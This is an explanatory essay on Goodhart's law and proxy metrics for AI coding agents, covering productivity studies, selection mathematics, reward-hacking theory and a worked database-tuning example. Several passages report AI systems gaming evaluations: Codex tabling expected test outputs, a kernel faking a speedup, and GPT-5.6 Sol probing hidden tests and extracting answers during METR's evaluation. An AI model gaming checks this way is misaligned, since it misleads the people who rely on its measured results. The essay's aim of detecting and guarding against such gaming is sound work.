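Many organisations count activity, such as lines of code or merged pull requests, instead of waiting for these outcomes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how well activity tracks finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the weekly effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

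| Measure | Added by autocomplete | Added by agents that work alongside the developer | Total with all tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

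Commits rose by 180 per cent in total, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Someone who rewarded an agent for lines of code would greatly overstate its effect on releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They fitted a production function in which code and human effort are poor substitutes. With their values, a standard form of this function gives the output of a stage as

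(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where x is the change in what the previous stage supplies and human effort stays constant. If x is 3.28, the increase in lines of code from autocomplete, output rises by a factor of 1.54, close to the measured 1.51 for files. Even with unlimited code, it could rise by a factor of only 1.59. Applying the formula at each of the five later stages gives 1.09 for releases, against a measured 1.10. The close match is partly by construction, because the team chose the values to fit these results. Agents exceed the limit at some stages, since they also do some of the later work, such as opening pull requests.

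The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. As a check, the team applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI, and found that commits settled 23 per cent higher after developers adopted it. Bias of that size could not explain the rise in commits with the AI tools, but the smaller effect on releases is more doubtful.

Use also did not rise with the number of releases. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Total downloads of new apps on Google's Android store did not rise either, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, as they had before agents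 arrived. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, but the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use.

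The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code.

The review of pull requests changed more. The share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Each reviewer handled twice as many requests, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company counted merged requests throughout, but a merge in 2026 was weaker evidence that a person had examined the code.

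He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat. Neither figure measures how hard the code will be to maintain, and the researchers say their checks don't show the value of the added code. That value matters to the company's decision because spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold over nine months.

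Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the estimate for older repositories was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference arises because the older code has been edited for years.

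## When a cheap measurement can stand in for the goal

People use proxies such as merged pull requests, simulated latencies and five-minute training runs because the goal is slow or expensive to observe. These proxies often agree fairly well with the goal on ordinary candidates. But a search keeps only its highest scorers, which may be unlike any candidate people tested the proxy on. A proxy is worth optimising only if it ranks those high scorers correctly, while mistakes among mediocre candidates matter much less.

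This kind of failure is usually called *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Mathematically, though, selecting by a proxy may help, stop helping or do harm, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

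### Errors that follow a bell curve

In the mildest case, the proxy and the goal are *jointly normal*. Each follows a bell curve, and the average goal value rises in a straight line with the proxy score. If both are measured in standard deviations above the average candidate and their correlation is r, a candidate with proxy score m has an expected goal value of r × m. Picking the best of N candidates by proxy therefore yields, on average, r times the gain of picking by the goal.

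The best of 100 candidates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting by a proxy whose correlation with the goal is r = 0.9 gains 0.9 × 2.51 = 2.26 standard deviations on the goal. With r = 0.5, the gain is 1.25, still half of what is possible. More candidates always help, but slowly. The weaker proxy needs more than 150,000 candidates to match what the better one achieves with 100.

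The correlation between proxy and goal is always lower among the top-scoring candidates. Within the top 1 per cent by proxy score, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.54 and one of 0.5 falls to 0.18, because these candidates have similar proxy scores and the proxy's errors explain more of the remaining differences. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising. A weak correlation among the top candidates is therefore not enough reason to reject a proxy. It matters more whether the goal still improves as the search becomes more selective.

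### Rare errors that are very large

The winner's expected goal value is lower if one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate but is only average on the goal. It is r × m only when the pool contains no exploit, which has probability 0.999ᴺ. The table gives the winner's expected goal value with r = 0.9 among the honest candidates.

| Candidates tried | No exploits | 1 exploit in 1,000 | 1 exploit in 100,000 |
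|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, the search does best with 100 to 200 candidates, and by 10,000 it has lost everything it gained. This danger is hard to see in the overall correlation, which is still 0.86 if the exploits score 10 standard deviations above the mean. A random sample of 100 candidates also has a 90 per cent chance of containing no exploits.

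Developers often generate N outputs from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the quality of the chosen output also rose at first and then fell as N grew. Combining several reward models reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) warns that optimising a proxy can break its correlation with the goal and leave the system worse than it was before optimisation.

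### Why a correlation of 0.99 may not be enough

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens when the proxy equals the goal plus a gap that is independent of the goal. In their most worrying case of this kind, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gap follows a power law. A power law has *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Harder selection can then become counterproductive once the selected share of candidates falls below roughly

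√(1/r² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, this is just under half of the candidates, and with 0.99 it is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

That figure is a rough guide for one family of distributions, and others give quite different results. The formula comes from an approximation for small gaps and leaves out a factor that depends on the power law. For this family, the harm is limited because the expected goal falls back only to the average of the unselected pool.

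| Goal | Gap | Effect of ever harder selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with thinner tails than the goal | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes more accurate |

When the goal is heavy-tailed, an extreme proxy score is more likely to come from an exceptionally good candidate, which can protect the search. This protection could last a long time even when the gap between proxy and goal had the heavier tail. In one calculation, harm began only at about one candidate in 4 million, although the formula put the danger point at about one in 256.

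These results assume that the gap doesn't depend on how good the candidate is. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. When the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, the expected goal still rises without limit as the proxy score rises, as long as the goal varies more than the gap. But they constructed a heavy-tailed example in which poor candidates tend to have the largest gaps. Selecting for high proxy scores then drives the expected goal to its minimum, below what a random choice would give. In one version, once the required proxy score is high enough, doubling it cuts the expected goal to about a quarter.

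For coding agents, the second assumption is often more realistic. One GPU kernel scored a 283x speedup by skipping nearly all the work, which lowered its true value and also made the error in its score large.

### Four ways a proxy fails

The distributions show how large the errors are but not what causes them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes.

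| Kind | How the proxy fails | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects error, so the winner is worse than it looks | A training recipe wins because of a lucky random seed |
| Extremal | The search reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds | A bigger cache normally speeds up a database, but a search for the most cache hits takes so much memory that the machine slows down |
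| Causal | Something else raises both proxy and goal, so raising the proxy alone does nothing | Careful teams write more tests and have fewer bugs, and an agent copies them by adding trivial tests |
| Adversarial | An agent with its own objective manipulates the measure | Codex stored the expected outputs of the compiler tests in a table |

Each cause needs a different remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional errors are the easiest to handle, because statistics can correct for them. An engineer who knows how noisy a score is can lower the estimate for the winner or measure it again. Repeating the measurement doesn't help with the other three, because the proxy will give the same misleading score each time. An engineer can detect extremal failure only by measuring the goal on candidates from the new range. Detecting causal failure requires deliberately changing the proxy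 and checking whether the goal changes too, preferably in a randomised experiment.

Adversarial failure has become more common as models have improved, and it calls for correctness gates, isolation and monitoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted formulas to the decline in quality under selection. It left out adversarial effects because the models it studied were not capable of them, and warned that the formulas might break down once models became capable.

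### What the theorem on unhackable proxies proves

Some researchers conclude that every proxy fails if optimised enough, often citing Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines the problem strictly. A proxy is *hackable* if one of two behaviours can score higher on the proxy while the other scores higher on the goal. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and no increase in the proxy can lower the goal.

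"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it leaves out the kitchen. At worst, it gives the same score to two outcomes that the owner values differently.

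The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random, because a worse robot can then get a higher proxy score. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Another cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal.

A proxy is unhackable if raising its score never makes performance on the goal worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the goal does and those that give everything the same score. If the agent chooses from a finite list of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, and it can ignore some of the goal's distinctions. Training a model adjusts probabilities, so it resembles the first case. A search that picks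 one program from a finite list is closer to the second, though an engineer can't use the theorem to choose a proxy.

### Whether every proxy must fail

*The Verification Horizon* cites this work when it calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". That goes further than the theorem, which shows that some possible change in behaviour would raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. The agent may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and mention an earlier study in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

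Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more careful case about general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody knows how the gap between the measurement and the goal is distributed or when optimisation will start to do harm. They consider harm the plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation, but acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions. Their premise is too strong for most engineering tasks. A team may be unable to calculate in advance when harm will start, but it can see the goal stop improving if it can measure the goal on a few candidates during the search.

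Limiting the search can therefore keep an imperfect proxy useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing N in best-of-N selection. HedgeTune uses a sample of outputs scored on both the proxy and the goal to calculate the N with the highest expected goal score. The paper also states that, for any goal, this expected score can change direction at most once as N grows.

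That claim is too broad, because results can get worse and then improve as the number of outputs grows. If the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and those in its top 0.1 per cent, the output with the highest proxy score is good 40 per cent of the time with one output, 61 per cent with three, 7 per cent with 30 and 95 per cent with 3,000. Stopping when the goal first falls is still cautious, but it may miss a later improvement.

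A hard gate allows a longer search. In the earlier table, a gate that rejects 99 of every 100 exploits cuts their frequency from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and the best stopping point moves from 100–200 candidates to several thousand. The calculation assumes that new exploits keep appearing at the same rate, but an agent that learns from rejections may produce more of the exploits the gate misses.

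A proxy that would eventually fail if left alone may remain useful for as long as people keep checking it against the goal. This is the argument for updating the evaluator while the agent works. The Qwen Team's regularly updated monitor, for example, nearly eliminated the kinds of cheating it could recognise.

### When cheating changes the measurement

A measurement that worked for earlier systems can become unreliable when a new system exploits it more often. METR (2026) found this in June when it estimated the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

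| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs produce three estimates, depending on how cheating attempts are scored, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding these attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

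METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons for the same model even if they agreed on how to score cheating.

### Checking a proxy before using it

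Studies of reward models show that general accuracy is a poor check on how well a reward model will train another system. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained system. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its harder benchmark, built from new prompts, correlate highly with later performance. The choice of test cases may explain part of the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy can mislead when the test outputs differ from those the model in training produces.

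For a new engineering task, this suggests the following procedure.

1. Collect candidates across the whole range of quality. Include some that the agent wrote in short trial runs and some that are deliberately bad, as mutation analysis does for kernels.
2. Measure both the proxy and the goal on every candidate. If the goal takes months to observe, past experiments have to supply this data.
3. Check how often the two agree on which of two candidates is better, first across all of them and then among the highest scorers. As with simulators, an error that affects all candidates equally does no harm.
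4. Decide in advance how often to measure the goal during the search, and what result will stop it.
5. Measure the winner's goal again, on data that played no part in choosing it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to make its product database answer faster. The goal is to reduce the average response time over a recorded day of customer requests, which takes six hours to replay on a copy of the system. The proxy is the average response time in a two-minute replay. The existing program averages 100 milliseconds per request in both replays, and the gate rejects any candidate whose answers differ from the existing program's.

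The team collects 40 candidates: 24 from trial runs of the agent, 8 written by the team's engineers and 8 made deliberately bad. Measuring the goal on all of them takes 240 machine-hours, or one day on ten machines. The gate rejects six of the bad candidates. Of the two that pass, one has stored the answers to the replayed requests, and the other delays writing data to disk until the timer has stopped. The team therefore draws new requests for each round of the search and keeps the timer running until all writes have finished.

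The 32 honest candidates form 496 pairs, and the proxy ranks 422 of them (85 per cent) in the same order as the goal. The proxy looks less reliable when the team examines only the eight fastest candidates, with times in milliseconds.

| Candidate | Two-minute replay | Ten-minute replay | Full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 73 | 78 |
| B | 63 | 67 | 70 |
| C | 64 | 76 | 83 |
| D | 66 | 68 | 69 |
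| E | 67 | 70 | 74 |
| F | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| G | 70 | 77 | 80 |
| H | 72 | 75 | 76 |

These eight candidates form 28 pairs, and the two-minute replay orders only 15 of them correctly, barely better than chance. It would pick A, although D is faster over a full day. A and C keep a lot of data in memory, and the memory takes more than two minutes to fill up and slow them down. A ten-minute replay orders 24 of the 28 pairs correctly. Because the team chose the longer replay after seeing these candidates, it also tests the replay on eight new ones. The replay orders 22 of their 28 pairs correctly, and the team adopts it as the proxy.

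Repeated full-day measurements of the same program differ by about 1 millisecond. After every 200 attempts, the team will run the full-day measurement on the top four candidates. It will stop when the best result improves by less than 2 milliseconds in two consecutive checks.

| Candidates tried | Best ten-minute replay | Best full-day time among the top four |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66 | 68 |
| 400 | 61 | 64 |
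| 600 | 57 | 62 |
| 800 | 51 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 71 |

The search stops at 1,000 candidates, and the team keeps the 62-millisecond program from the third check. The last 400 attempts brought the search's largest improvements when judged by the proxy alone. An engineer reads the 44-millisecond program and finds that it postpones reorganising its indexes until after the first ten minutes. The team can add a check for this and resume the search from the 62-millisecond program.

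The replays took 167 machine-hours and the full-day checks took 120, compared with 6,000 for measuring every candidate over a full day. However, the 62-millisecond result was the best of 20 full-day checks, all on the same recorded day, so luck probably contributed to it. On a recording from another week, the old program again takes 100 milliseconds and the new one takes 64. The team therefore reports a reduction of 36 per cent instead of 38, and moves a small share of live customers to the new program before it replaces the old one.
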